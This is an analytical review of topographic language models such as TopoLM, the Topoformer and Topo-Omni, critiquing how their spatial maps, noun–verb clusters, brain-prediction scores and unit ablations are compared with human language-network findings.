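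Similarity between clusters is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Every cluster was included because its units preferred sentences to non-words, so the clusters were likely to agree about those two conditions even on new material. Only the two intermediate conditions were free to vary. Averaging also makes the profiles more alike, since each published profile covers a cluster of more than 100 units. If single units vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of random groups of 100 vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Random groups of language-selective units from the control would therefore probably have similar profiles too. Neighbouring units in TopoLM resemble each other, which leaves more room for its clusters to differ. Their agreement therefore means a little more than it would in the control, and comparing the two models would show how much more.

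### Nouns and verbs

For the noun–verb test, Rathi and colleagues reanalysed scans of 22 sighted people from Hauptman and colleagues' study and found separate noun-preferring and verb-preferring areas in the left hemisphere. They then gave the same words to the models. The table shows the Moran's I values they report for these words and for the single words from Moseley and Pulvermüller. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is after readout smoothing.

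| Contrast | Brain | TopoLM | Control | Topoformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noun pairs against verb pairs | 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| Concrete nouns against concrete verbs | – | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.84 |
| Abstract nouns against abstract verbs | – | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.84 |

On the noun and verb pairs, TopoLM's raw maps are much smoother than the control's. Blurring narrows the gap from 0.37 to 0.21 because it raises the score of a scattered map more than that of a smooth one. After blurring, the control scores 0.60, the same as pure noise blurred in the same way. The raw values are therefore the better measure of the spatial loss's effect.

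The control's Moran's I of 0.11 is slightly puzzling, because nothing in its training favours one arrangement of units over another, and a random arrangement of 784 units gives almost zero on average and rarely more than 0.04. Rathi and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. It makes little difference to the comparison with 0.48, but it matters more for the abstract words, where TopoLM scores only 0.23.

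### Why the brain scores 0.96

The brain's score comes from a group map that combines 22 people, whereas TopoLM's comes from a single model. Combining people can make a map much smoother than any one person's. Suppose that half the variation in each person's map is a perfectly smooth pattern that everyone shares, and the other half is noise, unrelated between people and between neighbouring points. Each person's map then has a Moran's I of about 0.5. Averaging 22 maps leaves the shared pattern intact and divides the variance of the noise by 22:

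$$I\approx\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/22}\approx0.96.$$

So a group score of 0.96 can come from individual scores of around 0.5, close to TopoLM's raw value. Real scans are messier, since scanner noise is smooth and people's noun and verb areas don't line up exactly. But the example suggests that the gap between 0.48 and 0.96 is weak evidence that TopoLM is less organised than a human brain, and that blurring the model until it reaches 0.81 doesn't make the comparison fair. Scores for each of the 22 people would be more useful.

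Moran's I also does not measure where the patches are. A model with one large noun patch could have the same score as a brain with five small ones in other places. Rathi and colleagues therefore show that TopoLM and the brain both have clusters for this contrast, but not that their layouts match.

### Concrete and abstract words

Moseley and Pulvermüller scanned 18 people reading single words. In the brain regions they examined, they found different responses to concrete nouns and concrete verbs, but no evidence of a difference between abstract nouns and abstract verbs. TopoLM's maps show the same pattern. Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, a statistically significant difference, while the control's values were almost the same for both. Blurring the activity first did not change the pattern.

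This is the most informative of TopoLM's results, because uniform smoothness would not produce it. It also suggests that the noun and verb clusters are really clusters for objects and actions. Moseley and Pulvermüller drew a similar conclusion about the brain in a paper whose title states that local activity "indexes semantics, not lexical categories". So the result doesn't show that TopoLM maps a grammatical distinction, but it does fit the Topoformer's strong maps for broad differences in meaning.

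The human study detected no difference for abstract words, but it tested 18 people and may have missed one. TopoLM's score for abstract words is also about twice the control's, which suggests weak clustering rather than none. The model received each word alone, so its response is sensitive to tokenization, because a word split into two tokens is a longer input than a word kept whole. If concrete nouns and concrete verbs were split at different rates, some of the clusters could reflect the number of tokens. Counting the tokens in each of the four categories would be an easy check.

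### Smooth maps without detectable selectivity

The Topoformer looks more like the brain than TopoLM does on the noun and verb pairs if Moran's I is the only measure. It scored 0.66 against TopoLM's 0.48 before blurring, and 0.85 against 0.81 after. But only 10.61% of its units responded significantly more strongly to one category than the other on these pairs, and none did on the concrete or the abstract words. The Topoformer is the clearest published case of a model with smooth maps in which a standard test detects little or no linguistic selectivity.

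The three raw scores also hardly vary (0.66, 0.60 and 0.61), as we would expect if Moran's I mainly measures the general smoothness of the sheet. TopoLM's scores on the same three contrasts range from 0.23 to 0.80, so they must depend more on which words are being compared.

Rathi and colleagues report "no evidence" for noun–verb clusters in the Topoformer, which seems slightly too strong for the word pairs. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5%, so most of the 10.61% of units that were significant should have genuine preferences. No units were significant on the single words, but this may partly reflect the smaller sample. A unit whose preference amounts to half a standard deviation would have a t of about 6.0 with 288 pairs per category, but only 2.2 with 40 words per category. A t of 2.2 passes the correction only if more than half of the units do at least that well. The Topoformer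 could therefore have preferences too weak to detect with 40 words per category. TopoLM's units did pass with the same 40 concrete words of each kind, so their preferences must be considerably stronger.

The Topoformer did show clusters on the language localizer. Rathi and colleagues explain its noun–verb result by suggesting that items of one or two words give its attention maps little context to use. This can only be partly right, because a difference between nouns and verbs in the incoming vector can pass through the attention layer even when the input is a single token. The token's attention weight is then 1, and the layer's output is the token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. TopoLM could be used to test the explanation because it has separate sheets for attention and feed-forward outputs. If the explanation is right, TopoLM's noun–verb clusters should be clearly weaker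 on the attention sheets.

The comparison doesn't show which spatial method is better, because the two models also differ in training data, training task and number of attention heads, any of which might affect how strongly units distinguish nouns from verbs. Testing the single-head control that Binhuraib and colleagues trained alongside the Topoformer would help narrow down the cause. If few of the control's units were selective, the Topoformer's low selectivity would likely be due to its training, whereas if many were, its spatial devices would be the likely cause.

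### Integration windows in TopoNets

Deb and colleagues looked for a different kind of organisation in their GPT-Neo TopoNets: how far back in the text each unit's response reaches. They used a method by Skrill and Norman-Haignere that swaps words in the input and measures how much a unit's activity changes as the swapped word gets further away. The influence of a word at distance $\Delta$ is modelled as a mixture of two curves:

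$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The first term is a power law, which fades slowly, and the second is an exponential, which fades fast. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the two are similar one word back, at 0.50 and 0.61, but nine words back the power law is at 0.10 and the exponential at 0.01. $c$ sets the balance between them, so a unit with $c$ near 1 uses distant context and a unit with $c$ near 0 uses mostly the last few words.

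Exponential windows dominated the early layers and power-law windows dominated the middle layers, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere had found in ordinary models. On the sheets, Deb and colleagues identified clusters of exponential units, clusters of power-law units and a third type that neither curve described. They present their model as the first topographic language model to reproduce evidence from brain recordings that areas of the language cortex differ in how much context they integrate.

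They describe the clusters from pictures, shown alongside maps of the baseline models, and report no statistic such as Moran's I for them. Some clustering is also almost guaranteed, because TopoLoss makes neighbouring units respond similarly to any text, including text with swapped words, so any property calculated from those responses will tend to be similar too. The maps would be more informative if they showed something that smooth weights do not imply, such as short and long windows arranged the same way across several training runs.

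### Language, reasoning and theory of mind in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied three cognitive localizers to Topo-Omni, their multimodal model with one continuous sheet. They fed the text directly to the language part, bypassing the vision and audio parts. In the table, the effect size d′ is the difference between the average responses to the two kinds of material, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts d′ into the probability that a random response to the preferred material exceeds a random response to the other, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

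| Network | Contrast | Units | d′ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Sentences against lists of non-words | 622 | 1.39 | 84% |
| Reasoning ("multiple demand") | Arithmetic problems against questions about short stories | 586 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | Questions about false beliefs against questions about outdated photographs | 598 | 0.15 | 54% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but only the language network is strongly selective. The responses of the theory-of-mind network to its two kinds of question overlap almost completely. Arithmetic problems differ from stories in vocabulary as well as difficulty, so the reasoning network might respond to number words. The theory-of-mind contrast is the most closely matched of the three, which may partly explain why its effect is so small.

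The main text gives no comparable figures on these three networks for the version fine-tuned without the spatial loss. For the visual localizers, AlKhamissi and colleagues report that this version reproduced the response profiles of human brain areas about as well as Topo-Omni did. The same could easily be true of the cognitive networks, since both versions come from the same pretrained model and Topo-Omni's fine-tuning changed its behaviour very little. If so, the selectivity would come from Qwen's original training, and the spatial loss would have gathered the selective units into patches.

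### Predicting the responses of five readers

Comparing selectivity relies on contrasts that researchers choose in advance. Binhuraib and colleagues also compared the Topoformer with brain activity directly. Five people in a scanner read 1,000 six-word sentences, each shown once for two seconds. Within five left-hemisphere language regions, the researchers kept the voxels that responded at least slightly more to sentences than to non-words.

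Let $X$ hold the voxels' responses to the sentences and $Y$ the responses of the Topoformer's units. The method finds a weighted sum of voxels, $Xw_x$, and a weighted sum of units, $Yw_y$, that vary together as strongly as possible from sentence to sentence. It then finds more pairs of sums, up to ten in total. The weights were calculated from 80% of the sentences, and the remaining 20% were used to check whether each pair was still correlated.

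In the Topoformer's last layer, the first two pairs generally passed this check in the queries, keys, values and attention outputs, while later pairs were less likely to. The alignment was much weaker when Binhuraib and colleagues replaced the language regions with movement areas. It was not significant with an untrained Topoformer, although the first pair showed some alignment in some participants. A more standard method, which predicts each voxel separately from the model's activity, worked better for language regions than for movement areas, and better with the trained model than the untrained one. The Topoformer and the language network therefore share information about sentences, and the model acquired much of it through training, but the researchers could not easily say what that information is.

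The Topoformer's spatial organisation does not appear to contribute to the match. An ordinary BERT without the spatial devices aligned with the brain about equally well, as the authors had expected. Like decoding, the method ignores the units' positions, so reordering the units would not change any correlation. The analysis shows that certain weighted sums of units rise and fall together with weighted sums of voxels. It does not show that the model's map resembles the brain's, although the paper's title for the analysis, the "alignment of topographic representations", could suggest this. Both sets of weights vary smoothly across space, but no test compared their spatial arrangements.

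The third pair shows that two smooth maps can look equally brain-like but carry unrelated information. In the example participant whose maps the paper prints, the pair's weights were smoothly arranged in both the brain and the model, but the two sums did not vary together on new sentences.

### TopoLM's Brain-Score

Rathi and colleagues used Brain-Score, a set of standard benchmarks, to test how well a weighted sum of a model's activity predicts brain responses. TopoLM scored 0.78 on average and its control 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average hides a split between the four sets of recordings:

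| Recordings | Participants and material | Better predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank and colleagues (2014) | 5 people listening to eight stories | TopoLM |
| Fedorenko and colleagues (2016) | 5 people reading 52 sentences, recorded with implanted electrodes | Control |
| Pereira and colleagues (2018) | 9 people reading 384 sentences and 6 reading 243 | Control |
| Tuckute and colleagues (2024) | 5 people reading 1,000 six-word sentences | TopoLM |

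The ranking also depends on the method. The authors repeated the comparison on three of these sets with representational similarity analysis, which tests whether sentences that produce similar activity in the model also do so in the brain. TopoLM now did better than the control on Pereira's recordings and worse on Blank's, reversing the first result. The control remained ahead on the electrode recordings, but those data are so noisy that the authors advise caution about the average. With only one trained model of each kind, these results don't show a clear advantage for either.

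Both methods ignore the units' positions, as does the method used for the Topoformer. The scores therefore indicate that the spatial loss preserved most of the brain-relevant information, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that TopoLM's layout resembles the brain's. A test of that claim would have to use the positions, for example by checking whether neighbouring units in the model best predict neighbouring voxels. The brain-prediction scores for TopoNets and Topo-Omni come from vision, where Topo-Omni matched its version without the spatial loss in 11 of 12 brain regions.

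### Is the human language network divided by function?

All these comparisons depend on knowing how language is laid out in the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Fedorenko and colleagues have argued for years that the language areas work as a single network whose parts do much the same thing. In 2020 they reported that no part of this network was selective for syntax over word meanings. In a 2024 review, which Rathi and colleagues quote, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev write that differences between the areas' response profiles are not reliable even in well-powered studies.

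The noun–verb studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. Elli and colleagues found partly separate networks for the meanings of nouns and verbs in 13 people, and Hauptman and colleagues found distinct noun and verb areas using the same task. Shapiro and colleagues (2006) had earlier reported different areas for producing nouns and verbs.

These findings may not conflict, because the two groups studied different parts of the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues use the localizer to find each person's language areas and test only those. The noun–verb maps that Rathi and colleagues analysed cover the whole left hemisphere. A patch that prefers verbs could lie outside the language network, in an area that represents actions or movement whether or not anyone is speaking. The language network could then be uniform even if the cortex around it is divided by meaning.

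Scale could also explain the difference. Two regions can have the same average response even if each mixes smaller populations with different preferences. For example, Blank and Fedorenko (2020) found no evidence that the language regions differ in how much context they integrate, while Regev, Fedorenko and colleagues (2024), recording from inside the skull, found that smaller neural populations within the network do differ. Binhuraib and colleagues likewise interpret the smooth patterns in their five readers as organisation within a relatively uniform network.

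Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for a division by meaning in a recent preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They used features from two ordinary language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the brain activity of eight people listening to stories. They sorted the semantic features into five groups: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental content, and places. They used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which of five regions each group should match best. For example, they expected emotion features to do best in the anterior temporal and medial prefrontal regions. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72.

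This is suggestive, but it can't settle the dispute. The recordings did not include a localizer for each person, so Guo and colleagues used a group-level outline of the language network. The position of the language areas varies between people, so the outline will include some tissue that is not language-selective in a given person. If that tissue represents places or emotions, the regions would appear to specialise even if the language network within them did not. The predictions also came partly from maps of meaning across the whole cortex, not just the language areas.

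A more decisive experiment would run the localizer and the noun–verb task in the same people, and look for noun and verb preferences only within each person's own language areas. Researchers could run the equivalent test on TopoLM by overlaying its language clusters and its noun–verb clusters, which Rathi and colleagues report separately and treat as both matching the brain. The overlay would show whether the noun and verb patches lie inside the language clusters or beside them, and so provide a model-based prediction on the point that neuroscientists dispute.

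## Whether ordinary models have the same organisation, and whether models use it

A language cluster on TopoLM's sheet could be a group of units that any similar model develops, or it could exist only because of the spatial loss. Researchers can test this by looking for the same group in a model without a sheet. They don't need unit positions, because the t-test behind a contrast map works equally well on a plain list of units.

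### Language-selective units without a sheet

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the language localizer on 18 ordinary language models and selected the units that best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words. Switching off those units reduced performance on language tasks more than switching off the same number of other units. Ordinary models therefore contain language-selective units too. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

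Topo-Omni allows a closer comparison, because AlKhamissi and colleagues also fine-tuned a version without the spatial loss. They report in an appendix that both versions had similar numbers of selective units, with similarly strong preferences, for the language, visual and auditory localizers. These units were scattered in the version without the spatial loss.

In Topo-Omni, then, the spatial loss mostly grouped together units that were already selective. This may not be true of TopoLM, because TopoLM and its control did not start from the same pretrained weights.

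### Units shared by different types of agreement

The best evidence for grammatical groups in ordinary models comes from Kryvosheieva and colleagues (December 2025), who studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They selected the top 1% of residual-stream units for each of BLiMP's 67 types of minimal pair, so two sets would share about 1% of their units by chance.

Types of determiner–noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, types of subject–verb agreement 40%, and types of anaphor agreement (such as "themselves" with a plural subject) 23%. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two determiner–noun tests. One changes the noun and the other the determiner, so the overlap is less likely to come from units responding to particular words. Overlap was much lower in other BLiMP categories. The quantifier tests, for instance, had few units in common, although each reliably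 picked out its own units. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 types.

The grouping partly extends across languages. In Gemma, the only model used for this comparison, agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10%. The overlap between English and Chinese was 2.2%, which is not far above chance.

These percentages probably overstate the number of separate units. The residual stream carries each coordinate forward from layer to layer, so a coordinate that separates the sentences in layer 20 will often do so in layer 21, and the method counts it twice. This double counting doesn't explain why the results for agreement are more consistent than those for quantifiers.

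Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the attention and feed-forward outputs separately and found agreement units mainly in the feed-forward outputs. This may partly explain the Topoformer's weak agreement map, because the Topoformer has sheets only inside its attention layers. TopoLM has both attention and feed-forward sheets. If its organisation resembles that of the ordinary models, its patches for different types of agreement should overlap and lie mostly on the feed-forward sheets.

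### The search for violation detectors

A model can represent a property as a direction spread over many units, so examining units individually may miss it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) approximates the activity for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its grammatical role and adding up the results. This captured over 60% of the variation in each of three large language models. A linear transformation then mixes the combinations across the units, so no units need to be dedicated to "chef as object".

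Hardy and Padó (May 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in four layers of each of six models: GPT-2 small, three Gemma models and two Qwen models. As a control, they also switched off random features. Their search for violation detectors largely failed. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena significantly met all three criteria, and it did so in GPT-2.

The numbers behind this negative result are more mixed. The table gives the average change in log-probability when 15 features were removed from GPT-2. The last column is the change for unacceptable sentences minus the change for acceptable ones.

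| Phenomenon | Unacceptable sentences | Acceptable sentences | Shift towards unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Anaphor agreement | −0.17 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.39 |

For subject–verb agreement, removing the features made grammatical and ungrammatical sentences more probable by nearly the same amount, which is not what we would expect if the features detected violations. The results for determiner–noun agreement were much closer to what we would expect from violation detectors.

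Hardy and Padó's third criterion is also stricter than their description of it. They say that removing the features must affect unacceptable sentences more than acceptable ones, but their formula requires the unacceptable sentence to have the higher log-probability, on average, after the removal. Determiner–noun agreement fails this test, with a value of −0.52, even though the removal shifted the difference between the two log-probabilities in the predicted direction.

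If we use the shift instead, 12 of the 13 phenomena in GPT-2 moved further towards the unacceptable sentence than they did with random features. The published table doesn't show which of these shifts are significant. Most phenomena would still fail the second criterion, which requires acceptable sentences to stay almost unchanged. The features seem to carry some information about violations, mixed with information about how probable a sentence is in general.

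### Which units to remove for comparison

A model may contain a group of selective units without relying on them. An ablation tests whether it does by switching the units off and measuring what gets worse. Almost any damage to a model makes something worse, so interpreting the result depends heavily on what it is compared with.

Studies usually compare the selected units with an equal number of random ones. The random units should come from the same layers, because some layers may be easier to damage than others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) takes a related precaution by spreading its lesions proportionally across layers and components, and also includes a random lesion.

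Removing random units is not a sufficient control for removing a patch of a topographic sheet. Suppose a sheet of 784 units has 16 patches of 49, and each patch holds 49 near-copies of one piece of information. Removing 49 random units takes about three from each patch, so every piece of information loses about 6% of its copies, and performance may hardly change. Removing one whole patch eliminates all the copies of one piece. Removing any patch, even one with no linguistic role, could therefore do more damage than removing random units. A fairer comparison is to remove an equally large patch elsewhere on the same sheet, and preferably to test several such patches.

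Researchers should also test tasks that shouldn't need the units. If removing a noun patch costs 20 points on noun tasks and 19 on arithmetic, the patch matters to the model but not especially for nouns. Testing two patches on two tasks is better still. Let $D_{N,v}$ be the damage to verb tasks from removing the noun patch, and name the other three combinations in the same way. The interaction is

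$$(D_{N,n}-D_{N,v})+(D_{V,v}-D_{V,n}).$$

Suppose removing the noun patch lowers scores by 20 points on nouns and 5 on verbs, and removing the verb patch lowers them by 12 on nouns and 10 on verbs. The interaction is (20 − 5) + (10 − 12) = 13, which is clearly positive even though removing the "verb" patch harms nouns more than verbs. A double dissociation is much harder to obtain, because removing each patch must harm its own category more than the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located units selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models and removed each set in turn. The interaction was significantly positive in all 17, but only five showed a full double dissociation. The results also depended on how a unit's importance was measured.

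### How to switch a unit off

Many studies remove a unit by setting its activity to zero, which may be far from its normal value. Zeroing a unit whose activity is usually about 50 changes the layer's output far more than zeroing one whose activity is usually about 1, whatever the two units represent. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that units with unusually large activity could explain the damage that AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found after removing language-selective units. It also objects that they did not check whether the damage was specific to language.

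Setting each unit to its average value, or to its value for a similar sentence, disrupts the model less. Even then, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) points out that a lesion can put a model into states unlike any in training. The paper treats lesions as stress tests, which don't directly show what a component normally does.

Studies should also measure the damage on different material from that used to choose the units. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a Cinderella task and a sandwich task to search for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a particular type of aphasia. The sets found on the two tasks had heads in common, but removing a set found on one task rarely produced the intended type of aphasia on the other.

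### Ablating grammatical units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs for each phenomenon to select units and measured BLiMP accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Units changed | Selected units | Random units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
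| 1%, set to average activity | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Damaging a small number of the selected units does much more harm than damaging the same number of random ones. When 5% of units are damaged, even random damage is so harmful that the choice of units makes little difference.

The last row is harder to interpret. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used one average over all units and layers instead of each unit's own average. In five of the seven models, this average is so close to zero that the intervention is practically the same as before. Nearly all of the rise in the loss from random ablation, from 1.7 to 5.8 points, must therefore come from GPT2-XL and Gemma, whose combined loss would have to be about 29 points higher. The shared average can be a very unusual value for many of their units, so this row is weak evidence about the agreement units.

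The effect also varied widely between models. Setting the selected 1% to zero lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek's by only 0.8. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points.

These ablations don't test the paper's main finding, that different types of agreement share units, because they measure each phenomenon only after removing its own units. If the shared units have the same function in all types of agreement, removing the units found with subject–verb pairs should also impair performance on anaphor agreement, and impair it less on quantifiers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues leave the importance of the shared units to future research.

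*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama-3 that carry information about parts of speech. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. An ordinary model can therefore have neurons that matter for nouns and verbs without having clusters like TopoLM's.

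### Strong responses and strong effects

Whether an ablation does specific damage seems to depend on how researchers choose the units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly in a theory-of-mind or arithmetic contrast. They set these units to zero in 11 language models and five vision-language models, and did the same with random units and the least active ones.

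Removing the selected units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the arithmetic units also hurt performance on theory-of-mind questions more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The theory-of-mind contrast had only ten stories in each condition, so the selection may have been unreliable. Still, Topo-Omni's theory-of-mind network comes from the same kind of contrast, between false beliefs and outdated photographs, so we shouldn't assume the model uses that network to reason about beliefs.

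Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, obtained much clearer results by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. They used minimal pairs that require different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each feed-forward neuron, they estimated the effect of replacing its activity with the value from the other problem:

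$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{other}}-a_{\text{original}})\times\frac{\partial\,\text{(preference for the correct answer)}}{\partial a}.$$

Suppose neuron A's activity changes by 4 between the two problems, and a change of 1 alters the model's preference by 0.01, so its estimated effect is 0.04. Neuron B's activity changes by 0.5, but a change of 1 alters the preference by 1, so its estimated effect is 0.5. A contrast map could easily highlight A, although B's estimated effect is over ten times as large.

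Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. They then gave the neurons chosen for one task their values from the alternative input while the model performed another task:

| Domain for which the neurons were chosen | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
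| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is strong evidence that ordinary models have functional groups and rely on them. It includes a comparison with unrelated tasks, and ablating the neurons also harmed performance on tasks that weren't used to select them. Setting the neurons to zero or to an average value gave similar results, so the damage is unlikely to be due to the ablation method.

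GPT-2, tested as a weaker baseline, separated language from everything else but did not separate different types of reasoning. TopoLM is about the size of GPT-2 small, so we shouldn't expect its sheets to separate them either.

Researchers could colour a topographic sheet by each unit's estimated effect on the model's answer instead of by its selectivity. A compact patch on that map would be better evidence of what the model uses than a patch on a selectivity map, because TopoLM's spatial loss directly makes neighbouring units' responses alike, but not their effects.

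### Driving and suppressing Topo-Omni's clusters

The causal evidence for patches on these sheets is only about perception. AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened on Topo-Omni's visual clusters for faces, bodies, scenes and objects, but not on its language cluster or its reasoning and theory-of-mind networks. The experiments on TopoLM and the Topoformer measured responses, task performance and similarity to the brain, but did not test the effect of removing a linguistic patch.

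For each visual category, they calculated the average activity for that category minus the average for all the others. If $v$ is this difference and $a$ is the units' activity for an image, they replaced $a$ with

$$a+\lambda v.$$

A positive $\lambda$ drives the cluster and a negative one suppresses it. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for almost every image. Driving the body, scene and object clusters had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced face identification to nearly zero and left identification of the other categories largely intact. Suppressing the other clusters reduced face identification only modestly, which is close to the comparison with a patch elsewhere on the sheet.

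They conclude that the face cluster is both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. "Necessary" may be too strong, because suppressing the units with $\lambda=-1$ makes their average response to a face equal to their average response to everything else, rather than switching them off. The altered units then indicate that the image is not a face, which could prevent the rest of the model from recognising a face it could have recognised without them. Setting the units to their overall average would remove the information without adding false information.

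The experiment also doesn't show that the layout matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no equivalent intervention on the version without the spatial loss, which had units similarly selective for faces. Suppressing those scattered units might have the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that one can use localizers to perform similar ablations in non-topographic models.

### Organisation that was found and not imposed

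If the groups on a map reflect how language models generally process language, they should reappear when researchers retrain the model from different random weights or use a different spatial method. They should also exist in the control model once researchers match its units to the topographic model's.

Unit numbers are arbitrary, so researchers would match units by running the same text through both models and pairing each unit with the one whose responses are most similar. The result depends on whether several units may share a partner. Suppose a patch has four units that all have a correlation of 0.9 with the same control unit, while the next-best control units reach only 0.2. If all four can share that partner, the average match is 0.9, and the patch appears to exist in the control. If each needs its own partner, the average drops to about 0.38. In this example, the control has one unit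 with the patch's response pattern but not a group of them, and the spatial constraint probably produced the extra copies. This could well happen with TopoLoss, which tends to reduce the number of independent patterns in a layer.

Comparing relations between groups avoids the matching problem. One could select the units for every BLiMP phenomenon in each model, rank the pairs of phenomena by how much their units overlap, and compare the rankings across models. Han and colleagues did this with their 46 tasks. The average Kendall correlation between any two of the six models was 0.70. If there are no ties, two pairs of tasks chosen at random have the same order in both models about 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the broad groups are not accidents of one training run, although the models may have learned from similar text.

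The papers on TopoLM and the Topoformer contain no such evidence, because each describes only one training run per model. Rathi and colleagues gave both models the same noun and verb materials, but they compared smoothness and selectivity and did not match the groups of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Topo-Omni's selective units with those of a control, but they did not match the units one to one or compare random seeds or spatial methods.

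### Is a layout useful if it reveals nothing new?

Even if ordinary models have the same groups, a map could still be useful, because patches could make selective units easier to find. Classifiers decoded the test sentences about as well from the Topoformer's control as from the Topoformer itself, but few people could learn much from a list of classifier weights.

This is a reasonable argument for drawing maps, but a weaker one for training models to have them. A computer can calculate overlaps from lists of units, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 2,211 pairs of phenomena without a map. A picture helps most when the reader doesn't yet know what to compare, but someone has to choose the contrast before drawing a contrast map.

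AlKhamissi and colleagues used Topo-Omni to search for new contrasts, and found groups of video clips, showing animals and natural landscapes, that also produced distinct activity in human brains. But they grouped the clips with a separate model and scored each group by the median t value over all of Topo-Omni's units, which does not depend on where the units are. They mention that a non-topographic variant could replace Topo-Omni.

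They also argue that compact clusters make interventions easier to target. This mainly helps neuroscientists who want to imitate an electrode or a magnetic pulse, which affects all the tissue nearby. In software, switching off 80 scattered units is no harder than switching off 80 adjacent ones.

The larger problem for someone who wants to understand a particular language model is that TopoLM's map describes only TopoLM's own units. The map helps with another model only if the same groups form under different training methods. Sorting the units of the model being studied avoids this problem without reducing its performance, although the resulting map is less orderly.

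An experiment could show whether the extra order justifies its drawbacks. People would see maps from a topographic model, maps made by sorting an ordinary model's units, and plain lists of selective units, then predict which abilities suffer when a given group of units is removed. Some of the maps should come from randomly labelled sentences, to measure how often people find a meaningful patch where there is none.
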